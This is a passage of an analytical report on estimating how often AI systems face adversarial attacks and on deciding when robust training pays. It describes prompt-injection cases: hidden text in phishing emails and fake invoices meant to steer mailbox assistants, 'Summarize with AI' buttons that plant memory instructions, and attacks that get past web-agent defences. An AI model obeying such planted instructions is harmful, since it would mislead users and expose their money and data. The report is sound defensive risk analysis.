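Whether an agent follows planted instructions also depends on what the user asks it to do. Andrews tested three Claude models in a coding agent, and by default they did not act on instructions in the test headers. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they followed the instructions in 7 of 9 runs. Andrews also cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without protective measures and 11.2% with them. Agents could therefore follow instructions planted on the web much more often than they do now if the people planting them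 adopted better methods.

### From pages to encounters

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 pages a day, or 365,000 a year, and picks them at random. With 8 injected pages per million and 1% obedience, the estimates are:

encounters per year = 365,000 × 8 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 3

instructions followed per year = 3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

At that rate, one agent would follow an injected instruction about once in 30 years, and a company running 10,000 such agents would have about 300 cases a year. An agent that followed 0.2% of the injected instructions it encountered would do so 0.006 times a year, and one that followed 8% would do so 0.24 times a year.

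The estimate depends on several other assumptions, which the table varies one at a time. The last two rows use invented figures to show how much these assumptions could matter.

| Change to the estimate | Encounters per year | Followed per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.9 | 0.03 |
| The agent's software discards headers | 1.6 | 0.02 |
| Only theft and harmful commands count | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
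| The searches missed two in three injected pages | 8.8 | 0.09 |
| 1% of reading is on topics attackers target, where 1 page in 1,000 is injected | 6.6 | 0.07 |

Site operators put 5,408 of the 12,075 instances in headers, so discarding headers makes a large difference. Many agents may never receive this text, depending on which parts of a response their software passes to the model.

Counting only theft and harmful commands cuts the estimate by about 99%. The full count, which includes protective notices, is correct for adversarial attacks as a whole. But a bank that wants to know how often its agent will face attempted theft should use the much smaller number, then adjust it for the sources the agent reads.

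**Agents do not read pages at random.** Both groups that Zscaler found had pushed their pages up the search results so that agents would be more likely to open them. The last row of the table shows how a little reading on high-risk sites can matter more than everything else the agent reads. Popular sites may be safer, since Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. However, rates were elevated even on some well-ranked job listing, web hosting and shopping sites.

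Injected pages are also clustered. The 179 site operators had an average of 42 injected pages each, so an agent that works through one of those sites could encounter dozens in an afternoon, while another might encounter none all year. An average of three encounters a year doesn't mean that a typical agent will have three. Agent operators can get a better estimate by searching the pages their own agents have read.

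The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues can miss injections that are in other languages, use unfamiliar wording, are encoded, or appear inside images. It can also miss text that a website shows only to AI agents, because an ordinary archive will not contain it. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot. These sites already have a way to tell AI bots from people, but this doesn't show that they hide anything from people.

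The 8 per million is therefore a lower bound for text on the archived pages, and nobody knows how far below the true figure it is. The undercount is probably worst for the attacks that matter most, since a thief has more reason than a prankster to disguise an instruction. Checking a random sample of pages by hand would not help much, because at this rate a reviewer would have to read about 125,000 pages to find one known case. An operator could instead run a different kind of detector on the pages its agents have read and check how many of the cases that detector finds also contain a known phrase.

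### Email and other private channels

Common Crawl also omits most social media because it excludes sites that require a login or block crawlers. Google left social media for a separate study. The comments in the web count are a small sample of what users post publicly, but they can't be used to estimate the rate of attacks on a platform where an attacker can message a chosen account directly.

Prompt injection in email is even harder to count, since only the mail provider and the recipient can see the messages. One of the few large counts available turned out to measure something other than prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) had built a search signature for invisible characters, which can hide instructions from people while leaving them readable by an AI model. The number of matching emails jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News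 International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026).

TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* reports that Microsoft's researchers examined a sample of the matches and found no hidden instructions. The sender had used the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters would miss them. This could count as evasion if the filter used a machine-learning model, but it was not prompt injection. Counting the matches as attacks on AI assistants would have overstated the number of attacks by more than a million in one day.

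*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a real campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed. Each message had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text for an AI assistant. If the person overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might describe it as urgent and prompt them to open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

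Attackers can also choose recipients who control money. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 Sublime Security observed fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mainly to financial controllers. The emails combined familiar invoice-fraud tactics, including an expiring discount, with invisible instructions for any agent reading the mailbox. This supports the earlier argument that injection will spread first where criminals can add it to a crime they already commit.

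Legitimate businesses also use private channels. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Scanning pages for the usual override phrases would not reliably find these prompts. If the assistant stored one, the prompt could affect its later answers.

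The number of emails an agent reads is a poor measure of exposure when senders choose their targets. Suppose a company has 200 mailboxes with AI assistants and confirms six prompt injection emails in a year. The average is 0.03 per mailbox-year, but if all six went to two people in finance, the rate was 3 per mailbox-year for them and zero for everyone else. The company should calculate separate rates for people who can approve payments and for everyone else. Its filter may also have missed some of the emails.

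## Turning the evidence into a forecast and scoring it

Web scans, police records and fraud logs give rates for other people's systems. To turn them into a forecast for a particular system, a forecaster takes six steps in order:

1. Choose a reference class.
2. Set a starting rate.
3. Update it on the system's own records.
4. Add scenarios for organised campaigns.
5. State a range.
6. Fix a date and a scoring rule.

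Suppose a company has run 200 camera-guided delivery robots on city pavements for a year, has recorded no sabotage, and wants to know how much to expect next year.

### Reference class and starting rate

A good reference class matches the system being forecast in the offender's likely motive, the access an attack requires and the protection around the target. Road signs are a fair match for the robots, because a stranger has to walk up to either one and usually has little to gain from attacking it. The forecaster should choose the class before looking at the company's own record, since they may otherwise be tempted to pick whichever class agrees with it.

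Vandals ruin or steal roughly 1.3% to 3.9% of signs each year, so 0.02 incidents per device-year is a reasonable starting estimate. That rate covers every kind of sabotage, so the example does too. If a tenth of the incidents targeted the sensors, as in London, the adversarial attack rate would be a tenth of each figure below.

The starting rate also needs a weight, which determines how much new evidence it takes to change the forecast substantially. A gamma distribution, a curve that describes how probable each possible rate is, sets both the starting rate and its weight with two numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/b, and the forecaster can think of it as having already seen a incidents in b device-years. With a = 0.5 and b = 25, the mean is 0.02 and the weight is 25 device-years. This weight is suitably small because robots differ from signs in many ways.

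### Updating on the company's own records

A simple calculation shows how much an empty record can rule out. If each exposure has a chance p of an attack, the chance of no attacks in n independent exposures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would have left only a 5% chance of an empty record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. For 200 device-years, the bound is 0.015 a year, so the company can't rule out a true average of three incidents a year across its fleet.

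The bound ignores what happened to road signs. To combine the two, the forecaster multiplies the starting curve by the probability of the company's record. If the true rate is λ, then:

- the height of the starting curve is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ)
- the chance of k incidents in exposure E is proportional to λ^k × e^(−Eλ)
- their product is proportional to λ^(a+k−1) × e^(−(b+E)λ)

The product is another gamma curve, with a + k in place of a and b + E in place of b. The updated mean is therefore

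(a + k) / (b + E) = (0.5 + 0) / (25 + 200) ≈ 0.0022 incidents per device-year

| Incidents in 200 device-years | Updated mean rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 0.0067 |
| 4 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.091 |

Four incidents would leave the estimate at 0.02, because the starting rate predicts four for a fleet this size. The weight given to the starting rate also matters. With a = 5 and b = 250, the starting rate is the same, but a record with no incidents lowers the estimate only to 0.011, five times the earlier result. A forecaster should therefore publish a and b so that readers can see how much of the result is judgement.

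The calculation also assumes the company notices every incident. If it notices only 20%, its 200 device-years count as 40, and the updated mean is 0.5/65, or about 0.0077. This correction works even when the recorded count is zero, unlike the earlier one for unrecorded attacks.

### Adding an organised campaign

The update treats incidents as independent and the rate as constant. An organised campaign breaks both assumptions, so it needs its own line in the forecast. Suppose there is a 5% chance next year of a campaign against the robots, with 0.6 incidents per device-year, about the rate for London's emission cameras. The mean becomes

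0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.0022 ≈ 0.032

The campaign accounts for 0.030 of this total, or more than 90%. A year without incidents has cut the ordinary rate to a ninth of its starting value, but the total is still higher than the 0.02 the forecaster started with.

The quiet record has so little effect on the total because all 200 robots went through the same year in the same city, which gives the company only one observation of whether a campaign forms in a given year. If the 5% estimate is given the same weight as observing one campaign in 20 years, a single quiet year lowers it to 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Ten quiet years would lower it to 1 in 30, or 3.3%. Running 2,000 robots instead of 200 would make the estimate of the ordinary rate much more precise but would hardly change the estimated chance of a campaign.

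Other cities are a better source of evidence on that chance. A forecaster could list schemes that put unpopular devices on streets, count the years each has run, and see how many provoked organised sabotage. The list has to include little-known schemes, because the well-known ones are known for the damage they suffered. If several kinds of campaign are possible, each gets its own chance and rate. The six scenarios that Meyer and colleagues developed for vehicles could serve as a starting list.

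### Stating a range

The mean of 0.032 implies 6.4 incidents next year in a fleet of 200, but the gamma curve and the campaign scenario together give a more useful forecast.

| Outcome next year | Probability |
|---|---|
| No incidents | 69% |
| 1 to 3 incidents | 24% |
| 4 or more, without a campaign | 2% |
| A campaign, with about 120 incidents | 5% |

The ordinary rate is uncertain, with a 95% chance of being below 0.0085. The overall mean depends more on the chance of a campaign. It would be about 0.008 if that chance were 1%, and about 0.09 if it were 15%. A forecaster who can't choose between those chances should report both means.

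### Fixing the date and the scoring rule

An example of a forecast that can be scored is "There is a 31% chance that the company will record at least one deliberate act of sabotage against its robots between 1 January and 31 December 2027." It covers only recorded incidents because nobody can score a forecast of unrecorded ones. If the company expects to miss many incidents, it should lower the probability accordingly.

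The Brier score is the usual scoring rule for yes-or-no questions. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 31% scores 0.10 if the outcome is no and 0.48 if it is yes. On average, forecasters get their best score by stating the probability they believe.

For rare events, the logarithmic score is better than the Brier score, which barely separates a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The logarithmic penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. If the rare event occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1%, 6.9 for 0.1%, and infinite for 0%. The infinite penalty discourages forecasters from calling an attack impossible.

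The company should also forecast whether there will be 20 or more incidents, because a campaign would show up in that range. A forecaster who accounts for a possible campaign gives this a 5% chance, while one who leaves it out gives it less than one in a million. In a quiet year, the first forecaster's penalty is 0.05 and the second's is almost zero. In a campaign year, the penalties are 3 and at least 13.8.

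One year's outcome isn't enough to judge a 5% forecast. If 40 operators each made such a forecast every year for five years, the 200 forecasts would imply about ten campaigns, and a total of zero or 30 would be evidence that the forecasts were too high or too low. The test is weaker if campaigns spread from city to city, because the outcomes are then not independent.

### How well exploit prediction works

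Software security already has large-scale forecasts like this. Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each published software flaw in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of EPSS. Sensors around the world, including decoy machines, recorded which flaws attackers tried to exploit each day, whether or not they succeeded. The system also used 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its vendor, its age and whether anyone had published code to exploit it.

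The researchers trained a machine-learning model on a year of these records and tested its forecasts on December 2022, which was not in the training data. The model consists of many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

They compared it with simpler rules for choosing which flaws to fix. CVSS, the standard severity score, rates flaws from 0 to 10. Metasploit is a widely used collection of ready-made exploits.

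| Rule for choosing flaws | Share of all flaws chosen | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of chosen flaws exploited that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |
| In Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| On CISA's list of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| Allows an attacker to run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| CVSS severity of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |

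Severity alone was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would try to exploit. EPSS was far better, with a Brier score of 0.0162. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 of the 192,035 flaws that month, or about 4%. Giving every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040, so EPSS's error was roughly 60% lower.

The fifth version of EPSS, announced for 15 June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633, against 0.514 for the fourth version on the same data, where guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking 1. The people who build EPSS produced all these figures. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST, the organisation behind EPSS, does not share the underlying data or the model's code. But the daily scores are public, so anyone with their own record of attacks can check them.

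*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) reports that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited, because its designers left past exploitation out of the model. The omission was only partial, since the third version used CISA's list as an input. Mell and Spring suggest replacing the score with a probability of 1 for any flaw known to have been exploited, if the aim is also to fix those flaws. An AI operator that borrows a general forecast should likewise give priority to its own incident log.

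Mell and Spring also show how small monthly chances add up. For one flaw in a WordPress plugin, the EPSS estimate of the chance of exploitation never exceeded 16% for any 30-day window. Multiplying the chances that the flaw went unexploited in each of 20 windows gives a 30% chance that nobody exploited it, and so a 70% chance that somebody did. The method assumes the windows are independent, and slight overestimates in each month compound into a large one over the whole period.

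### How often a demonstration leads to an attack

The share of flaws that attackers have exploited depends on how much time they have had to do so. Jacobs and colleagues observed attempts on 6.4% of all published flaws between July 2016 and December 2022, close to the 6% that Cyentia found. Mell and Spring estimated in January 2025 that attackers had exploited 1.5% of flaws published since March 2023 and 14.6% of flaws of any age. The 14.6% estimate relies on older and less accurate scores.

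The latest figures are lower still. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of known exploited ones, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The main reason is that discovery has sped up. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list rose 37%. In October, Microsoft's monthly release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. But sources disagree about how far attacks have kept pace with discovery. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that, by Google's count, exploitation rose almost 100%.

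A published flaw is only a weakness, whereas working exploit code is closer to a laboratory attack on an AI system. As a group, such code contributed more to EPSS scores than any other kind of information, but most of it goes unused. Jacobs and colleagues counted 24,133 flaws with public exploit code. Attackers tried at most about a third of these in December 2022, even assuming that every flaw they tried that month had public exploit code.

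Figures for confirmed attacks on new flaws are much lower. VulnCheck (2026) tracked exploits for 10,480 of the flaws published in 2025 and added about 420 flaws from that year to its known-exploited list, so at most 4% of the demonstrations had led to a confirmed attack by then. Figures for the first half of 2026 in Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) imply a ceiling of about 6%.

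Attackers seem much more likely to try an attack once it is packaged in an easy-to-use tool. They tried 60.5% of the flaws in Metasploit within a month, at least partly because its users need little skill. Its developers may also prefer flaws that are already popular with attackers, so the tool may not have caused all of those attempts. For AI systems, a paper that describes an attack is therefore weak evidence that attackers will try it, and a publicly available tool that runs the attack is stronger evidence.

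Attackers may also exploit a flaw that no one has publicly demonstrated. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### Four demonstrated attacks

These numbers come mostly from sensors on internet-facing networks, which seldom detect attacks on cars or medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues give a flaw in remote car keys as an example of what their data would probably miss. A laboratory attack on car keys has since become a common crime.

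A keyless car unlocks when it exchanges radio messages with a key nearby. *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (Francillon, Danev and Capkun, 2011) showed that cheap equipment could carry those messages over a longer distance, so that the car responded as if a distant key were nearby. The researchers tested ten models from eight manufacturers. Encryption did not help, because a relay passes the messages on without reading them.

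By 2022/23, offenders had manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts in England and Wales, according to the official crime survey cited in Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned*. London's police put the share there at about 60%. Some of these thefts involved jamming or other tricks, so the share for relay attacks alone is lower. Which?'s *Keyless tech is contributing to wave in car thefts say insurers* reports that thieves could easily buy the devices online and that the insurer LV found keyless models the easiest to steal.

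If the US agencies' accusations against six Chinese companies are right, copying a model by querying it has also moved from academic demonstration to real use. Researchers have found no real use of two other attacks they often cite.

| Demonstrated attack | Who already wanted the result | Easier route | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying a car key's signal | Car thieves | None that was clearly easier | Common |
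| Copying a model through its answers | Rival developers | None as cheap | Six companies accused |
| Optimised sticker on a stop sign | Very few people | Bag over the sign | None found |
| Patterned hat against face recognition | People avoiding identification | Ordinary mask | None found |

Both attacks that caught on gave people a result they already wanted and had no easier way to get. This fits the earlier cost comparison but only weakly supports it, because the four cases were chosen for their outcomes. For the same reason, they can't be used to estimate what share of demonstrations become crimes.

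"None found" is also provisional. For stickers, it is based on the 2023 search of the AI Incident Database. LV recorded a 59% rise in car thefts between 2021 and 2022, more than ten years after the relay demonstration, so attackers could still find a use for a sticker attack first shown in 2017.

### Attackers who react

A forecast can change what attackers do. If it leads operators to protect some systems and neglect others, attackers may move to the neglected ones. Jacobs and colleagues raise this possibility for EPSS, though they knew of no evidence that it had happened and had not investigated it in depth.

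However, an attacker who switches has to learn a new method, find new targets and perhaps buy new tools. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that adapting usually takes effort or money, and that probabilities are useful once one assumes attackers with realistic knowledge and costs. The record of EPSS supports this. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the third version lost only a little accuracy in the two years before it was replaced, and still easily beat the second. If attackers had responded quickly to the scores, accuracy should have fallen faster.

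That evidence comes from thousands of attackers, most of whom probably never look at EPSS. A frontier AI developer facing a few well-funded rivals can expect them to respond faster. Its forecast should state which protections it assumes, such as a query limit or identity checks, and expire if they change. The developer can also keep the forecast confidential and give a dated copy to an outsider to score later.

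### Attacks that come in clusters

Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws never showed up in more than one in 5,000 organisations, so an average rate across organisations describes almost none of them. It also found that a third of exploitation activity periodically goes dormant, so a few quiet months don't show that attackers have lost interest.

Clustering affects the range more than the mean. Suppose the robot company had recorded 20 incidents. If 20 unconnected people were responsible, the gamma calculation gives about a two-in-a-million chance of no incidents next year. If two groups had carried out ten each, the forecaster should count two events. With the same starting values, the chance that no group strikes next year is then about 20%. The expected number of incidents is around 20 in both cases, but the company should be much less surprised by zero or by 50 in the second.

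Logs should record which incidents seem to come from the same attacker. When nobody can tell, the forecaster can run the calculation once assuming a single attacker and once assuming separate attackers, then report the wider range.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Observation can confirm the forecast "Someone will eventually use adversarial stickers against cars" but can't refute it, since an attack could still happen after a year without one. Herley proves that this is true of any claim that an event will occur, unless the claim specifies a time interval. He had used a six-character password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, but that didn't refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

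As a result, defences pile up, because each new laboratory attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. Qualifiers such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" also keep defences in place, because anyone can say after a quiet year that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that finding no difference counts against it.

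A date and a counting rule make a forecast only partly testable. A year without a campaign is consistent with a 5% chance of one, but also with a 30% chance. Herley notes that if an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a defence works would probably take several years of data on millions of users. Most AI operators will never have that much exposure for rare attacks, so they need to pool forecasts and records before anyone can say whose probabilities were better. Sceptics who claim that attacks are rare should also give a number and a date.

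### Signs that should trigger a revision

A yearly forecast can go out of date in days. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that figure from the security company Rapid7. VulnCheck's own count is slower, with a median of 80 days from publication to known exploitation in the first half of 2026, but that was down from 120 days in 2025. The forecaster should list in advance the events that will reopen the forecast, so that nobody has to decide under pressure whether something counts. The most useful signs are:

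- **A tool anyone can use.** Examples are a public program that runs the attack or a device for sale, as with car keys and, more recently, the prompt-injection kits advertised on criminal forums.
- **A first real case against a similar system.** Google did not wait for widespread harm before it reported finding an attacker with a previously unknown exploit that it believed AI had helped develop, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The attacker had planned to use it widely.
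- **Lower costs.** Zhuo and colleagues expect AI agents to make each attempt much cheaper.
- **Organisation among opponents.** London's camera campaign shows what to look for.
- **A change in the system itself.** For instance, an agent might gain permission to spend money, or a company might publish its model's parameters.

The size of the revision depends on how much more often the sign appears before a campaign than in ordinary years. Suppose an online group that tracks the robots would appear before 60% of campaigns but in only 5% of other years. Seeing such a group multiplies the odds of a campaign by 60/5, or 12. The odds rise from 1:19 to 12:19, a probability of 39%, and the mean rate rises from 0.032 to about 0.23 incidents per device-year. The 60% and 5% are invented, and a real forecaster would have to estimate them from past campaigns and from groups that were not followed by a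 campaign.

Some evidence suggests a lower rate. Evo's *Keyless car theft devices finally banned but more needs to be done* describes Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which makes it an offence to possess or supply electronic devices for stealing vehicles, with up to five years in prison. A forecaster might lower the expected theft rate a little when such a law takes effect, but should wait for new theft counts before lowering it much, since thieves who already own a device can keep using it.

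## Using the forecast to decide which robustness work comes first

An operator can use the forecast to choose between defences. One of the most expensive is robust training, which means training a model so that manipulated inputs rarely change its answers. This is usually done by adding attacked examples, with the correct answers, to the training data. The resulting model is often less accurate on ordinary inputs, even on days when nobody attacks.

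### When robust training pays

Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model with a robust one using five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of predictions that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy lost through robust training.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- cₐ is the cost of an error on an attacked input.

They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model. The robust model resists the attacks, but it still makes its usual mistakes, on attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. The average cost of errors per prediction is then:

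ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

Setting the two equal and cancelling the terms they share leaves

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

The published article has two algebra mistakes. Its simplified equation is missing a z, and a later equation that adds the cost of training has a minus sign where there should be a plus. Its results are still correct for the case where both kinds of error cost the same and the formula reduces to z = pA.

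The table applies the formula to two models that are each 95% accurate.

| | Common attacks | Rare attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions attacked | 1% | 0.001% |
| Attacks per million predictions | 10,000 | 10 |
| Cost of an attacked error compared with an ordinary one | Equal | 1,000 times as high |
| Largest accuracy loss worth accepting | 0.95 points | 0.94 points |

If an ordinary error costs $1, then 10,000 common attacks that each cost as much as an ordinary error do the same $10,000 of damage as 10 rare attacks that cost $1,000 each. Preventing the rare attacks can therefore justify losing as much accuracy on ordinary inputs as preventing the common ones, which are a thousand times more frequent. To decide whether robust training is worthwhile, an operator needs to know the cost of each successful attack as well as the attack rate.

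Raff and colleagues' equation implies that robust training helps most when the ordinary model is most accurate, though they write the opposite. The acceptable loss rises with A because a more accurate model has more correct answers for an attacker to spoil.

### How much accuracy robust training costs

Measured accuracy losses are often larger than one percentage point. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) collects results for a standard set of small images. In one case robust training reduced accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and in another from 95.6% to 90.0%.

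The loss in accuracy also grows with the strength of the attack that the training covers. In the Gmail study, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the file-type model was 99% accurate. Training it to resist 10-byte changes lowered its accuracy to 97%, and training it to resist 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. If misrouting a malicious file is as harmful as an ordinary mistake, a two-point loss is worth accepting only when at least about 2% of files are attacks. If it is 1,000 times as harmful, the same loss is worth accepting when about one file in 50,000 is an attack.

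The researchers still rejected robust training, partly because attackers who changed more bytes than the training had covered succeeded almost every time. Google instead adopted the secret scrambling step, which added less than a microsecond per file. The researchers used a single round of scrambling because several would have made the model much less accurate.

For web-browsing agents, developers can add a guard, a separate model that checks pages for planted instructions. False alarms interrupt legitimate work, which has the same effect as lost accuracy. *WARD* (2026), which presents a new guard, tested several guards on harmless pages and found that they reduced agents' task performance by 0.25% to 11.5%. The new guard reduced it the least. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 33 of 41 defences needed extra computation. Most could not support tasks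 in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads, which is much of what people want agents for.

Robust training can improve a model's ordinary performance instead of reducing it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* for models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. When this happens, z is negative, and robust training is worthwhile even without attacks if it costs little.

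### How the assumptions affect the answer

**Every attack beats the ordinary model, and none beats the robust one.** Both assumptions favour robust training. To drop them, let s be the share of attacks that fool the ordinary model and r the share that fool the robust one. The acceptable loss becomes

z = cₐp(s − r) / (cₙ(1 − p))

Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, and robust training reduces the attackers' success rate from 35% to 15%. The acceptable loss of accuracy is then 0.2 percentage points, about a fifth of the earlier figure.

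Robust models can fall far short of the assumption. For the model whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, the original formula with equal costs gives a break-even point of about 8% of inputs attacked. Samsinger and colleagues put the break-even point at about 17% by using the accuracy that researchers had measured under attack. Defences for web agents also do badly. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

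Treating the attack rate, p, as fixed can bias the answer either way. If attackers learn that the ordinary model is easy to fool, p may rise. A rise from 1% to 3% would triple the acceptable loss, from 0.95 to 2.85 points with equal costs. But if attackers respond to a robust model by finding another way to get the same money, the company gains less than the formula predicts.

Samsinger and colleagues let attackers choose whether to attack. If an attack is worthwhile against the ordinary model but not against the robust one, there may be no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice. Attackers leave when the operator uses the robust model, so the operator has reason to switch back to the ordinary model, which is more accurate, and then the attackers return. In the stable outcome, the operator uses each model some of the time, and attackers attack just often enough to make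 the two models equally good for the operator.

A robust model is the better choice only if attackers control enough of the inputs. If they control only 1%, the ordinary model may still be better, even when they attack at every opportunity. A fall in attacks after an operator deploys a robust model doesn't prove that the model is unnecessary, since the model may have caused the fall.

**Training is free.** The first version of the formula leaves out training costs, which also favours robust training. Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. If it adds D to the cost of training a model that will make N predictions before its replacement, it pays when

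N × (cₐp(A − z) − cₙ(1 − p)z) > D

For the common attacks in the table, if each error costs $1 and robust training loses only 0.5 points, the robust model saves $0.0045 per prediction. Recovering a $100,000 training bill would take about 22 million predictions, and a company that retrains every quarter would have to pay that bill each time.

### Cheaper measures

Raff and colleagues recommend that most companies start with measures outside the model. Each has costs and weaknesses of its own.

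| Measure | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | A payment card or security key makes each attempt harder | Puts off some honest users |
| Random audits | People check a sample of predictions and estimate how many are attacks | Can easily miss rare attacks |
| Regular retraining | An attack designed for the old model may fail on the new one | The attacker can design another |
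| Signed data | A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed an example or its label | Bad data may already be there when the company signs it |

An access check adds little unless it is harder to get past than the model itself. Knowing the customers also helps. For example, Raff and colleagues describe a translation customer who appears to live in France but sends requests in many language pairs, none of which include French. That customer may be copying the model, so someone should check.

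Audits help a company decide whether to use robust training, though they don't stop attacks themselves. Suppose a company's model is 95% accurate, and errors cost the same on adversarial and ordinary inputs. If an audit shows that p, the share of inputs that are adversarial, is probably below one in 1,000, the company should give up less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy for robust training.

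Signatures protect data only after someone has labelled it. An attacker can still submit misleading examples or get a job as a labeller, as in the survey case where labelling staff sabotaged the work. But the attacker can damage only new data, so the company can return to an earlier version of the dataset. Having several people label each example makes sabotage harder.

A cheap measure can also remove the case for an expensive one. Suppose a company's model is 95% accurate and makes 10 million predictions a year, 10,000 of which are attacks. An ordinary error costs $1 and a successful attack costs $20, so the attacks cost $200,000 a year. The company could choose either of two measures:

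- Robust training that loses one point of accuracy would save $188,000 on attacks and add about $100,000 in ordinary errors. The net saving is about $88,000, before the cost of training.
- An identity check that costs $50,000 and stops 70% of attacks would save $140,000, for a net saving of $90,000.

If the company introduces the check first, the remaining attacks cost $60,000. Robust training could then save only about $56,000 on attacks while still adding $100,000 in ordinary errors, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Operators should recalculate the value of robust training after introducing each cheaper measure, using the remaining attack rate.

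Raff and colleagues still see a need for robust models in some organisations. They name banks and also governments, which may face attacks from other states with enormous resources. They include successful companies whose models are built into other companies' software, because one compromised model can affect every customer. Their case studies add two situations in which attackers may have full knowledge of a model. One is after a data theft, and the other is when the company ships the model to users who can take it apart, as with antivirus software.

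They also expect that, as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest route, so they recommend that every company include robustness in its long-term plan.

### Ranking four systems

Expected loss shows where attacks cause the largest losses now. An operator also needs to know the lead time, meaning how long a defence takes to build, because losses continue until it is finished. The table compares four systems. The agents' attempt and success rates come from earlier estimates, as does the robotaxis' attempt rate. The robotaxis' success rate comes from the tests on commercial cars. The other figures are invented.

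| System | Attempts a year | Success rate | Cost per success | Expected loss a year | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud model | 3,000 | 30% | $400 | $360,000 | 1 month |
| 10,000 web-browsing agents | 300 | 1% | $50,000 | $150,000 | 1 year |
| Sign readers in 500 robotaxis | 1 | 6.7% | $500,000 | $33,000 | 3 years |
| Shop chatbot that grants discounts | 2,000 | 10% | $30 | $6,000 | 1 day |

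The fraud model has the highest expected loss, so its team should keep working on it now. The order changes if the operators wait for attacks to increase before starting on a defence. If attempts rose tenfold, the loss during the lead time would be:

- $1,500,000 for the agents
- $1,000,000 for the sign readers
- $300,000 for the fraud model
- about $160 for the chatbot

The agents and sign readers therefore need early work, even though their losses are smaller than the fraud model's today. Work on the chatbot can wait because its owner can cap discounts in an afternoon.

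The rise is unlikely to be the same for every system. People already attack fraud models for a living, so a tenfold jump there would be surprising. A campaign against robotaxis could raise the rate much more, since London's emission cameras were damaged at more than forty times the rate of North Carolina's road signs. A fortyfold rise would cost the robotaxi company $4 million over three years and make the sign readers the first priority for robustness work, unless the company took its cars off the road.

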